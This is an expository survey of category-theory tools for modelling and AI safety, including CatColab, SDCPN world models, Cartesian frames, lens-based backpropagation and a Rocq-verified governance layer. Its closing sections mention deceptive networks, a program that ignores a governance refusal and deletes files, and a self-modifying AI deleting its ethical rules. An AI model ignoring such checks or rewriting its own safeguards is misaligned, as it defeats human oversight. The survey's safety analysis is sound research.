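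The toolkit described in *Composable disease modelling* (Montes-Olivas, 2026) is a better example of independent use. Epidemiologists at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine and Swansea University are building it on AlgebraicJulia, and none of them co-wrote the StockFlow paper. They want users to be able to choose a disease model, divide the population into groups, specify who mixes with whom, and switch interventions on or off without rebuilding the rest of the model.

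AlgebraicJulia generates the team's disease models, but the team's own categorical packages for contacts and interventions are still in development. They use other software to fit models to data and search for the best policy. Their policy tool is the only part of their contribution listed as published, and it isn't yet in the categorical layer. Montes-Olivas says that category theory and the Julia language may be unfamiliar to many epidemiologists, and the team is offering workshops and interactive notebooks to help.

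### Rebuilding a published model

In *Why build a categorical model?* (2026), Tim Hosgood, who works on CatColab, rebuilt other researchers' model of the immune response to respiratory viruses. The original consists of six differential equations, a table of parameters and an informal picture. He wanted a diagram precise enough to produce the equations, so that the original modellers could point to any part they thought was wrong.

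To draw it as a diagram, he had to make choices that the equations leave open. For example, one term for the activation of B-cells is m₁V(1 − B), where V is the amount of virus, and this multiplies out to m₁V − m₁VB. The two forms are equal, but the first suggests one biological process and the second suggests two, so whoever draws the diagram has to choose between them.

The final diagram has 13 interactions. Hosgood put warning signs on two of them, the growth of target cells and the activation of B-cells, because they didn't yet fit his rules. CatColab 0.6 has since added a language for systems of polynomial differential equations. All six equations are polynomials, so users should be able to enter the whole model in that language, but entering it wouldn't by itself show which terms belong to the same process.

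Hosgood also found it easy to make mistakes when working by hand. He reversed arrows, swapped parameters and created a second box by misspelling "interferon". In the original equations, p is the rate at which infected cells produce virus and q is the rate at which they produce interferon, but two intermediate diagrams in his slides still have these the wrong way round.

CatColab translates diagrams into equations automatically, which can prevent errors in that step. It can't detect that p and q are the wrong way round, because the result is a valid model of a different system. Non-categorical software also automates the translation. Baez and colleagues say that ordinary programs for stock and flow diagrams have had visual editors since the 1980s and simulate the equations their diagrams describe.

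### GLAIVE and stochastic Petri nets

Jade Master's projects aim more directly at AI safety. Master founded a company, Coherence Research, and a spin-off, the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification (GLAIVE), for the first phase of Safeguarded AI. *Developing correct-by-construction world models for verification of frontier AI*, a Manifund fundraising page for the work, proposes world models that people could trust because of how they were built. The models are stochastic dynamic coloured Petri nets (SDCPNs).

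These nets extend ordinary ones in three ways, according to a September 2026 article in the ARIA SgAI Notebook, where the programme's teams publish essays and working documents. Tokens carry data, such as a truck's age and brake wear. Events take a random time to happen. The data on a token can also change continuously, either predictably or with random noise. Mariken Everdij and Henk Blom developed the nets in the Netherlands in the early 2000s to estimate the risk of aircraft collisions, which are too rare to measure by observation.

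The article's main example is a company that delivers liquid nitrogen to a customer's tank. Under one policy, the company sends more after the customer has used 8 units since the last order. Some nitrogen also boils away. If the customer has used only 7 units when the last of the nitrogen boils away, they can't use an eighth, so the company never sends another delivery. A program can find this fault in a simple Petri net by listing every state the net can reach.

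That method requires a finite number of states. A model whose tokens carry a continuous quantity, such as pressure, has infinitely many states, and the article calls formal guarantees for such models an open research problem.

The Manifund page lists £279,000 from ARIA and says further donations would help with cash flow, because ARIA pays in arrears. GLAIVE also has a two-year grant from Renaissance Philanthropy to study machine-written proofs. ARIA lists GLAIVE's original project on categorical programming as closed, but Master reports that the SDCPN team will continue into the programme's third phase.

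Reported progress so far consists of further theory and a first method for checking SDCPNs by Monte Carlo optimization, which uses random simulations. Petrinaut, a Petri net editor from the software company HASH, already uses this method. The method can find failures but can't rule them out. If a disaster occurs in one run in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 ordinary random runs will miss it. Special sampling methods do better with rare events, but they still only estimate a probability.

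Master's next steps include a method for generating SDCPNs that are correct by construction, and theorems for analysing large nets in parts.

### Modelica and Simulink

Engineers already have mature software for joining models. In Modelica, a language dating from the 1990s, the modeller writes equations for each component and then connects the components. If we connect the battery and the lamp from an earlier section, Modelica sets their voltages equal, makes their currents balance, and solves the equations. The modeller doesn't have to specify which component provides the input. Simulink, a program from MathWorks, connects blocks with one-way signals and can combine continuous systems with state machines. A standard called the Functional Mock-up Interface lets engineers run models from different programs together.

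Baez and colleagues say that existing tools lack support for composition, by which they mean programs for stock and flow diagrams. Modelica does support composition, and its connections work much like the undirected wiring diagrams in CatColab.

The categorical design separates a diagram from its meaning, which lets CatColab solve, simulate or search the same Petri net. Modelica and Simulink don't provide this separation in the same general form. In Modelica, a model is a set of equations from the start.

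The other is a precise definition of maps between models. Baez and colleagues give the example of an epidemic model with separate stocks for people who recover and people who die. A simpler model combines them as "removed". Their definition allows this simplification only if the removal rate equals the recovery rate plus the death rate. If 9% of infected people recover each day and 1% die, the removal rate in the simpler model must be 10% per day.

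Maps like this could matter for safety, since Capucci and Myers use maps to transfer a certificate from a simple model to a detailed one. But StockFlow didn't support maps between open diagrams when Baez and colleagues described it. Engineers could use it to join models, as they could with Modelica, but not to simplify a part inside a larger model and check the result.

*Categorical Semantics of Cyber-Physical Systems Theory* (2020) suggests a less competitive role for category theory. The theory could connect descriptions of a system's design with models of its behaviour without engineers needing to see it.

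CatColab is much less ready for physical engineering. In February 2025, users could already draw a model of a moving fluid in CatColab and solve its equations with another program, Decapodes, but this was complicated to set up. By June 2026, CatColab had a built-in connection to Julia, but the connection so far ran only a proof-of-concept analysis. The next month, *More Flexible Interfaces for Specifying Simulations of Systems in CatColab* (Cuffaro, 2026) still presented a strategy for integrating Decapodes.

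### Lean and models written by AI

CatColab can check whether a diagram follows the rules of its language and whether a Petri net reaches a given state. In Lean, by contrast, we could prove that the epidemic's total population stays at 1,000 for every possible infection rate. AI companies now train their models heavily on Lean, so AI systems could help write such proofs. A team could also define stock and flow diagrams in Lean, but would then have to build the editor and simulator.

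In ARIA SgAI Notebook's *changing the frame*, CatColab's developers argue for more restrictive languages. They say that language models can easily write working code but tend to lose track of the assumptions behind it. If a language allows only models of a certain kind, software can reject many mistakes before a person has to look for them. People also need to be able to change the language when it proves too restrictive.

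Their example uses records of US airline tickets. A language model organizes the data into single flights, one-way journeys and whole tickets. Each flight belongs to a journey, each journey belongs to a ticket, and each flight also has its own ticket number. Following a flight to its journey and then to the journey's ticket should give the same result as using the flight's own ticket number:

journey ; ticket = ticket number.

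This is the same kind of equation as the rule about employees and their managers in the first section. The language model can suggest such rules, but a conventional program tests them against the data. Many pass and some fail. If this rule holds, the user can delete the ticket number from the flight records, because the software can always derive it.

This is a sensible way to divide the work, and it would also suit AI systems that draft world models. But Lean's checker can reject a language model's mistakes too, and a database programmer could write the same test. The developers' best argument is that ordinary databases make it hard to reorganize data under new rules, while category theory treats such a reorganization as a map between two plans. They don't report how many mistakes a language model makes with their method and with the alternatives. They also admit that their earlier Julia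 software for reorganizing data had usability problems even for programmers.

### Demonstrations and adoption

In *Growing the Topos tech team* (May 2025), the Topos Institute described CatColab as an early alpha. In January 2026, the developers said it had reached the stage where they could begin serious conversations with experts in other fields about what those experts need. The posts on versions 0.4 and 0.6 include no user numbers or benchmarks.

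One of those conversations was a five-day workshop in Pasadena that month. The American Institute of Mathematics report *Formal scientific modeling* describes an exercise in which three groups modelled an imaginary outbreak. With limited money, they had to decide how much medicine to order, whom to vaccinate, or how to divide the budget between treatment, vaccines and education. The organizers found the exercise very useful for showing how hard it is to combine models from different fields. The report lists scalability, usability and validation as unresolved, and leaves tests on real health problems to future work.

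AlgebraicJulia therefore has the strongest evidence of adoption, because an outside team of epidemiologists has chosen it as the foundation of its own toolkit. CatColab has working examples, mostly by its developers. CatColab 0.6 also has an experimental feature that imports Petri nets from HASH's editor, Petrinaut.

Neither CatColab nor Petrinaut has yet produced a published safety certificate for an AI system. The ARIA SgAI Notebook says the programme aims to use SDCPNs to model systems controlled by neural networks. But fixed rules make the decisions in all three of the notebook's worked examples, which cover gas deliveries, truck maintenance and a semiconductor factory.

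## Categorical accounts of agents and of machine learning

The software described in the last section models an AI system's surroundings much better than the system itself. Category theorists have also tried to describe the boundary between an agent and its environment, what the agent can do, and how a neural network learns.

### Cartesian frames

Most models of agents fix the boundary between agent and environment in advance. But we can treat a company, its sales department, or one salesperson as the agent. Scott Garrabrant, an organiser of the 2021 summit, wanted a theory that could compare these choices. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020), a set of slides, lists three sources for the theory: Marcus Hutter's model of an agent that exchanges signals with its environment, Judea Pearl's work on causality, and game theory.

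Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, a later paper for philosophers, define a Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds. It consists of

- a set A of options for the agent
- a set E of possible environments
- a function that gives the world a · e that results from option a in environment e.

We can write a small frame as a table. Suppose an agent decides whether to stop a machine that may be faulty:

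| | Machine is faulty | Machine is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | stopped, faulty | stopped, sound |
| Run | running, faulty | running, sound |

An agent can ensure a property of the world if every entry in some row has that property. If accidents happen only when a faulty machine runs, this agent can ensure that there is no accident by choosing "stop". It can't ensure that there is an accident, because a sound machine runs safely. An agent controls a property if it can ensure that the property holds and can also ensure that it doesn't. This agent controls whether the machine stops, but not whether there is an accident.

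Garrabrant also defined observation in terms of options. An agent can observe a fact if, for any two of its options, it has another that works like the first when the fact is true and like the second when it is false. The agent above can't observe the fault, because no row says "stop if faulty, run if sound". If we connect a perfect detector, the table gains two rows:

| | Machine is faulty | Machine is sound |
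|---|---|---|
| Stop only if faulty | stopped, faulty | running, sound |
| Stop only if sound | running, faulty | stopped, sound |

The first new row prevents accidents and lets a sound machine run. However, the agent still can't observe whether the machine will stop, because that would require a self-contradictory option like "run if the machine stops, and stop if it runs".

### Subagents

Mathematicians had already studied such tables under the name of Chu spaces, and had defined the maps between them. A map from one frame to another sends each option a of the first agent forward to an option g(a) of the second. It also sends each environment f of the second frame backward to an environment h(f) of the first. The two must satisfy

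a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f,

where ⋆ gives the resulting world in the second frame. So translating the option or translating the environment leads to the same world.

In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a driver chooses between a seaside road and a highway. She values the seaside road at 1 in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sun, and the highway at 5 in any weather. Then she discovers a country road worth 6 in any weather. A map from the old frame to the new one sends each road and each kind of weather to itself. The driver with two roads is a subagent of the driver with three, who could return to her old choice by committing never to use the country road.

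A member of a team is another kind of subagent. Suppose two operators each have a stop button, and the machine stops if either presses it. Together they can ensure that it stops or that it runs. One operator alone can only ensure that it stops, because the other is now part of the environment. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that we can obtain every subagent by reducing the agent's options and then moving some of the remaining choices into the environment.

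We can't always work out what a team can do from the frames of its members. If the worlds record only whether the machine stopped, an operator's frame is essentially the same whether the operator has one colleague or two. It shows that something else may stop the machine, but not what. Recording who pressed each button removes the ambiguity, just as recording the current solved the problem with the heaters.

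Category theory gives a single definition that covers both kinds of subagent and a very short proof that a subagent of a subagent is a subagent. Functors translate a frame, along with its maps to other frames, into a coarser description of the world, such as "accident" or "no accident". But the tables alone are enough to define what an agent can ensure, control or observe, and the 2021 paper puts most of the categorical details in an appendix.

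A frame describes what an agent could do but doesn't predict what it will do. Garrabrant and colleagues leave probabilities and most of the theory of preferences to later work. Knowing the worst an agent could do is often useful for safety, but someone has to list the agent's options first. For a large AI model, making that list is as hard as compiling the complete list of capabilities that Spera's method needs.

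### What followed Cartesian frames

By June 2021, Garrabrant was working on finite factored sets, the method for inferring causes that he had presented at the summit. He explains it in *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, an interview with Filan (2021). A factored set describes possible worlds with a list of questions, where every combination of answers corresponds to exactly one world. In the first table above, the questions could be "stop or run?" and "faulty or sound?".

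The aim was still to understand agents. A chess player predicts the result of a move before making it, so the result seems to cause the prediction, which causes the move, which causes the result. Garrabrant breaks this loop by treating the prediction as a less detailed version of the result. In his theory, a less detailed version never comes later than the full one and may come earlier. His definitions use only sets and ways of dividing them, without categories.

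*Factored space models* (2024) proves a related theorem about probability and causal structure, though not about Cartesian frames. Two variables depend on separate factors exactly when they are statistically independent under every probability distribution that makes the factors independent. For example, if the decision and the fault are separate factors, they are independent however likely each is.

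The original question about boundaries is still open. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) discusses a person holding a stick, which we could count as part of the agent or of the environment. It notes that a learning agent's best policy can depend on this choice, and leaves a precise mathematical treatment of such frames to further research.

### Structured active inference

Active inference is a theory of agents associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. An agent has a model that predicts what it will observe, and chooses actions meant to keep the world close to what it expects. In the usual version, the agent's possible actions and observations are fixed. Smithe (2024), in *Structured Active Inference*, asks how such a theory could describe someone getting on a bicycle, which changes what they can do and sense.

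Smithe gives each agent an explicit interface that can change with its state. Suppose a robot can grasp or move when its hand is empty, and release, lift or move when its hand is full. We can write this interface as the polynomial

y² + y³,

with one term for each state of the hand and an exponent that counts the available actions. The interface is a generalization of the pair of sets in a Moore machine, and its maps are a generalization of lenses.

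An agent then consists of a model and a controller with compatible interfaces. The controller keeps a probability distribution over the states of the world, updates it after each observation and selects an action. Connecting the controller to the model lets the agent simulate what might happen. Smithe also describes manager agents, which combine several lower-level agents into one using a rule that determines where each message goes.

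The first of his two main claims about safety is that a program could check an agent's plans in advance. For example, if a robot's hand is full, the plan "release, lift" is invalid because the hand will be empty when the robot tries to lift. The checker could reject this plan before the robot moves. However, it would accept "move, release" even if the robot would drop a brick on someone.

Second, people could state goals and limits as logical conditions, and managers could pass these to the agents below them. A condition such as "never release an object above a person" would exclude the brick plan, provided the agent's model correctly represents where people are. Smithe distinguishes this model from the real environment, and the two may differ.

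Ordinary programming languages can already check that a program performs operations in a permitted order. The categorical version would have an advantage if such checks carried over automatically when agents combined or changed their interfaces. Smithe's paper, an extended abstract about work in progress, contains definitions and sketches but no worked safety guarantee. He expects the logic to be important for verifiably safe AI, which is a reasonable but unproven hope.

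### Backpropagation as lens composition

Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which works out how each weight contributed to an error. As the first section showed, composing two lenses gives the chain rule of calculus. To include the weights, Crescenzi describes each layer as a lens with an extra input, whose backward map returns a correction for the weights as well as for the original input.

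Suppose the first layer multiplies its input by p = 3 and the second multiplies by q = 0.5. An input of 2 becomes 6 and then 3. If the correct output is 1, the error is 2. We want to reduce half the square of the error, so the response sent backward is also 2:

- The second layer returns 2 × 6 = 12 as the correction for q, and sends 2 × 0.5 = 1 back to the first layer.
- The first layer returns 1 × 2 = 2 as the correction for p.

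If we subtract 0.01 times each correction, p becomes 2.98 and q becomes 0.38. The output is then 2 × 2.98 × 0.38, or about 2.26, which is closer to 1. We can also write the error measure and the rule for updating weights as lenses, so a whole training step is a composition of lenses.

Brendan Fong and colleagues started this line of research in 2019, decades after engineers began to use backpropagation. The lens version gives exactly the same corrections, but its description is more general because it doesn't depend on one way of computing derivatives or updating weights. Crescenzi thinks it could challenge existing software, which often relies on mechanisms that are hard to run in parallel. To show that it is a working tool, programmers would need to use it to train the same networks faster or with less code.

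### The claim about all architectures

In a 2024 position paper, Bruno Gavranović and five colleagues made the much broader claim that category theory provides an algebraic theory of all neural network architectures. An architecture is the plan of a network, including its layers and connections but not its trained weights.

They started from networks with built-in symmetries, such as the image labeller mentioned earlier. If s is the shift to the left and f is the network, the symmetry is the equation

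f(s(x)) = f(x).

A recurrent network, which reads a list one item at a time, obeys equations of a similar kind:

- f(empty list) = start
- f(L followed by x) = cell(f(L), x)

If start is 0 and the cell adds its two inputs, the network turns the list 2, 5, 1 into 8. In both examples, changing the data and then applying the network gives the same result as applying the network and then making a corresponding change to its output. Category theorists call a function with this property a homomorphism of algebras. Choosing different operations gives different architectures.

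This is a good unifying definition, but these architectures already existed. Crescenzi says the approach offers insight into them and could inform the design of new ones. The survey's introduction also says category theory could help with deep learning's weak theory and unreproducible results, but doesn't say that it has done so. A more convincing success would be an architecture that the theory predicted before anyone tried it, and that outperformed existing ones in a fair comparison.

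Crescenzi also notes that making a network learn a functor, and so preserve structure, can improve learning. This is plausible, because a network that already treats shifted images alike doesn't have to learn to do so from examples. But engineers had already built such networks using ordinary symmetry equations. We would have to compare the categorical networks with those to find out how much the extra generality helped.

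### Baez's cautionary tale

The position paper influenced a company before anyone had tested the paper's broadest claims. In his February 2025 post on category theorists in AI, Baez describes Symbolica, a startup founded by George Morgan, a former Tesla engineer. Morgan doubted that current deep learning could keep improving until it solved every problem, and he wanted to work on symbolic reasoning. He received $2 million from the investor Vinod Khosla and started with an approach based on hypergraphs, which are graphs whose edges can join more than two points.

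According to Baez, the company then changed direction because of the position paper, and Khosla invested another $30 million. Morgan hired category theorists, including Neil Ghani, whose work on open games is discussed earlier. But Morgan was never fully convinced and still wanted to pursue hypergraphs. After continued disagreements, he fired some of the category theorists, and another resigned. Baez takes this as a warning that people who raise money on a researcher's idea may then have the power to dismiss the researcher.

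This is only Baez's account, and he says that nondisclosure agreements keep the people involved from discussing it publicly. It shows that category theory could attract investment based on a research proposal, but not whether the approach would have worked, because Baez describes a dispute about direction rather than a failed experiment.

### A framework for comparing architectures

Researchers have recently applied category theory to whole AI agents instead of single networks. In *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence*, de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib (2026) aim to compare designs such as reinforcement learning, causal reinforcement learning and AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent.

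One categorical framework separates the order in which an agent's components work from the methods they use. In its example of a car factory, the structure requires the axle to be in place before the wheels, but either a person or a robot can tighten the bolts. The framework also has a layer of conditions that an agent must satisfy to count as an example of an architecture. A particular agent is a functor that assigns a real process to each component in the architecture.

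de los Riscos and colleagues list convergence, stability and sample efficiency among the properties they hope to compare, but not safety. Their working paper deals mainly with architectures and only briefly with implemented agents, so it doesn't reach a safety conclusion that could depend on its categories. Someone could add a safety requirement to the layer of conditions. They would still have to prove that a particular trained agent met it.

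### Machine-checked governance

McCann (2026), in *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance*, aims at a safety conclusion. McCann works for Mashin, which makes a system for running AI workflows. A program in this system must issue a request to call a language model or contact a website. The system runs four checks before carrying out the request and three steps afterward, such as recording what happened. If a check fails, the program stops making progress and the request has no effect.

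McCann used the proof assistant Rocq to prove that every program run in this way satisfies a safety condition. Under this condition, the program may act on the outside world only while a flag is true. The flag starts as false, and a governance check sets it to true. The proof uses coinduction, a method for reasoning about programs that may run forever.

The published condition is weaker than McCann's description of it. Nothing sets the flag back to false, and a check sets it to true even when it refuses the request. A program that ran one check, ignored the refusal and then deleted every file would satisfy the condition. McCann's system doesn't do this, because it checks each request and blocks any that are refused. But for the theorem to include that guarantee, the condition would have to reset the flag for each request and require every check to pass.

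The category comes later in the paper. Its arrows are programs that take a value of one type, may issue requests, and return a value of another type. McCann uses the category to show that four basic operations can be combined to carry out any computation. McCann also proves that every arrow is safe, but this follows from the earlier theorem about all programs, because an arrow given an input is a program.

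The safety proof therefore doesn't depend on introducing this category, but it does use a library built around a monad, the pattern for chaining steps described earlier. A law from that library shows that applying governance to two programs and then joining them gives the same result as joining them first and then applying it. Programmers can use this compositional fact without knowing its categorical origin.

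McCann also compared a formal specification of part of the system with the running software on more than 70,000 random sequences of requests. The 188th input exposed a real bug that earlier tests had missed. This is good practical evidence for combining proofs with testing, though not for category theory. The theorem also doesn't show that the checks are well chosen. If they allow an AI agent to send email, the agent can still send a harmful email.

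### Transformers as ordered steps

In *Categorical Foundations of AI Agents*, Wang (2026) divides an agent's work into two phases. First, a person and a language model produce a plan, and then the agent carries it out. Wang defines a category for transformers, the architecture behind most language models, and others for agents and for coordinating their actions.

Transformers are built from 20 kinds of basic operation, such as averaging or multiplying by a constant. An object in Wang's category is a collection of labelled steps with a rule about which steps must come before others. Maps between transformers preserve the order of the steps and may rename labels, as long as they rename each label the same way everywhere.

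This can make very different networks look alike. Suppose two networks are identical except that one multiplies a number by 2 where the other multiplies it by −2. A map can rename "multiply by 2" as "multiply by −2", so the two networks have the same form in the category. But the first might raise an alarm in exactly the cases where the second does not. Wang's book has no chapter on safety, and a safety argument based on this category would need to add information about what the labels mean.

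### Where the dangerous properties are

A common objection to all these accounts is that they describe trained networks too abstractly to capture their dangerous properties. Two networks can have the same architecture and be trained through the same composition of lenses, yet one may be helpful and the other deceptive. The difference is in the values of their weights, of which a large model may have billions, and a description of the architecture doesn't tell us what those values make the network do.

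The best reply is that some guarantees hold for all possible weights. In the cascade described earlier, machine X stays within its limits if its inputs are between −1 and 1. Suppose a neural network supplies those inputs, and its last step replaces anything above 1 with 1 and anything below −1 with −1. The network then meets X's assumption whatever its weights are, so the cascade stays within its limits by the rule for composing certificates.

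In *AI Alignment from a Category-Theoretic Point of View*, a discussion started by the forum user Moby-Dick (2026), Baez says that Safeguarded AI aims to let people tell an AI system precisely what they want and check that it does exactly that, which he says is not exactly about alignment. On this view, researchers can prove that a controller is safe, or restrict what an agent can do, without finding out whether the AI that designed the controller has good intentions.

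This answers the objection for harms we can describe at the interface. Limiting a number to the range from −1 to 1 is easy, but no similar step removes deception from a paragraph of text. We would need a formal definition of deception and a way to check for it, and the architecture provides neither. Another contributor to the discussion, Jonty Male, says that researchers trying to define "agent" and "concept" increasingly use tools from applied category theory. If they succeed, others might eventually be able to look for goals or deception inside trained networks.

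A guarantee at the interface also holds only while that interface remains in place. Moby-Dick began the discussion by observing that a system able to change its own code could delete its ethical rules. Smithe's theory includes agents whose actions change their own structure, and it can represent each change as a map between systems. To keep the guarantee for the cascade, such an agent would have to prove that every change preserved the limit on its output.
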